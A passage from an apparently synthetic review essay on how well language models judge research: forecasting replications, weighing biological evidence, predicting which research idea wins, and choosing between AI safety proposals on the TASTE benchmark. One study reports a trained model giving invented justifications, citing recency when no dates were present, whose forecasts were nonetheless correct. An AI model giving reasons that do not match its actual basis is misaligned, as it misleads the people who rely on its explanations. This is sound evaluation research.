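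Suppose a team gives each claim in a group a 90% chance of replicating, and 61% of them replicate. Its Brier score for that group is 0.61 × 0.01 + 0.39 × 0.81, or about 0.32. This is worse than the baseline, even if those claims are more likely to replicate than the rest. If the team had said 61%, it would have scored about 0.24.

The Center offers two possible reasons for the drop: teams may have expected a replication rate like those in the earlier rounds, and the new claims came from a separate project on health behaviour. A similar change of subject can invalidate the statistical guarantees of conformal filtering. With only 41 claims, some of the drop could also be due to chance.

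All these scores are outsiders' assessments of other people's claims, so they don't measure an author's internal confidence. An AI system that ran an experiment may have logs and failed runs that an outside forecaster never sees, but it may also repeat its own mistakes every time. The SCORE results therefore don't show whether resampling an AI author, or probing its activations, would predict which of its findings hold up.

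### Weighing evidence for a biological hypothesis

Replications are slow and expensive, but large biological databases already contain the results of many thousands of experiments. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used three of these databases to build a much larger test. Several members of the team had also worked on Kosmos.

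Each test item states a hypothesis, such as that a particular drug lowers a particular gene's activity in one type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The correct answer comes from an experiment that is not among those results. Exactly half of the hypotheses are supported, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

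Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than 0.25 because their probabilities were generally too low. The low probabilities may partly reflect the test's design. The original databases are unbalanced, and the researchers selected hypotheses to reach an even split, so a model that expects most drugs not to affect most genes could be reasonable in a laboratory but underconfident on this test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse.

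Training helped more. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-30B on examples with known outcomes, using rewards that favour honest probabilities. The version that ranked examples best had an AUROC of 0.820 and a Brier score of 0.177.

The study also measured how models revise their probabilities after a new result, which a single confidence score can't show. When a result makes a model's odds ten times higher, the true odds should also be about ten times higher. For untrained Qwen3 answering without reasoning, they were only about 1.35 times higher. Every model overreacted in this way, though for one trained version the overreaction was small enough to be due to chance. The version with the best Brier score still overreacted strongly, so a model can give good final probabilities and still judge individual results poorly.

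The mistakes were systematic. On the drug experiments, all the models gave too little weight to results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism, judging by how biologists had ranked the evidence. That kind of result would matter a lot for an explanation such as (3), which is best tested by preventing memorisation in some other way.

When the researchers trained a model on two of the databases and tested it on the third, its calibration mostly carried over to the new subject, but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. Calibration may have carried over because all three databases had the same even split. A research agent working on a new subject could therefore state probabilities that are reasonable on average but fail to distinguish its more likely hypotheses from its less likely ones.

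Better probabilities can also help researchers decide what to test next. The team wrote a program that used a trained model to estimate how much each possible experiment would reduce the model's uncertainty, and ran the one expected to be most informative first. That first experiment yielded about 2.5 times as much information as one picked by the best frontier model. Asking the trained model directly which experiment to run gave no such advantage.

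### Predicting which research idea will win

Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026) tested a skill related to making predictions such as (4). They collected 11,488 pairs of published ideas in language processing and asked models which idea in each pair had done better on a given benchmark. The descriptions of the ideas left out results, names and dates.

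Each model saw every pair in both orders, and an answer counted only if it was right both times. Random guessing therefore scores 25%.

| Model | Ideas in language processing | Ideas in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with reasoning | 25.3% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first (best version in other fields) | 71.4% | 49.1% |

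An 8-billion-parameter model can evidently learn a lot about which methods tend to win, but much of its advantage over GPT-5 disappeared outside language processing. The training and test pairs in the main set came from many of the same leaderboards and the same years, although no idea appeared in both. The model may have learned, for example, which types of method do well on a particular benchmark. On a test set built by other researchers, the best version of the model still scored 67.5%.

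Its explanations were much weaker than its predictions. The version that did best in other fields gradually learned to write shorter justifications. Some of these claimed one idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. Rewarding only the forecast did nothing to prevent such worthless reasons for correct forecasts.

The study also didn't collect probabilities from the models, so it doesn't show whether a model would report lower confidence in choices that are more likely to be wrong. All the ideas had been good enough to appear in a paper. Ranking the unfiltered ideas of an AI research agent could be easier, because many are plainly bad, or harder, because they are less like the training examples.

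### Choosing between proposals with no known outcome

Some research judgements have no outcome to check. If a laboratory funds one proposal and rejects another, nobody learns what the rejected one would have achieved. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), tests models on such judgements. It has models choose between two AI safety research proposals and compares their choices with those of experts. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

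Newer models did no better. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two models scored near chance and one scored below it.

With only 92 pairs, these differences are hard to interpret. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 out of 20 attempts. The best model's 60% is at the edge of that range, and a score slightly below 50% doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. The gap between 60% and the human estimate of 77% is more convincing.

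Researchers can use expert labels to test whether a model makes the same choices as experts. They could also test whether its confidence is calibrated to expert judgement, meaning that experts agree with about 70% of the choices it makes with 70% confidence. This would be useful to a laboratory that wants a model to sort proposals as its own staff would.

The labels can't show which proposal would have led to better research. Suppose the experts pick the better proposal 70% of the time. A model that always picked the better one would agree with them on only 70% of pairs. A model that picked it 65% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated to theirs, would agree with them on 0.65 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.30, or 56%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the model's judgement was nearly as good as the experts'.

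The same limit applies to a recommendation such as (5). A developer could calibrate a model's confidence to a panel of experts' answers on whether they would remove duplicates before every large training run. But Rajtmajer and colleagues' systems partly matched expert judgement and still couldn't tell which findings would replicate. Testing the advice would require following it in some training runs and not in others, then comparing the results and costs.
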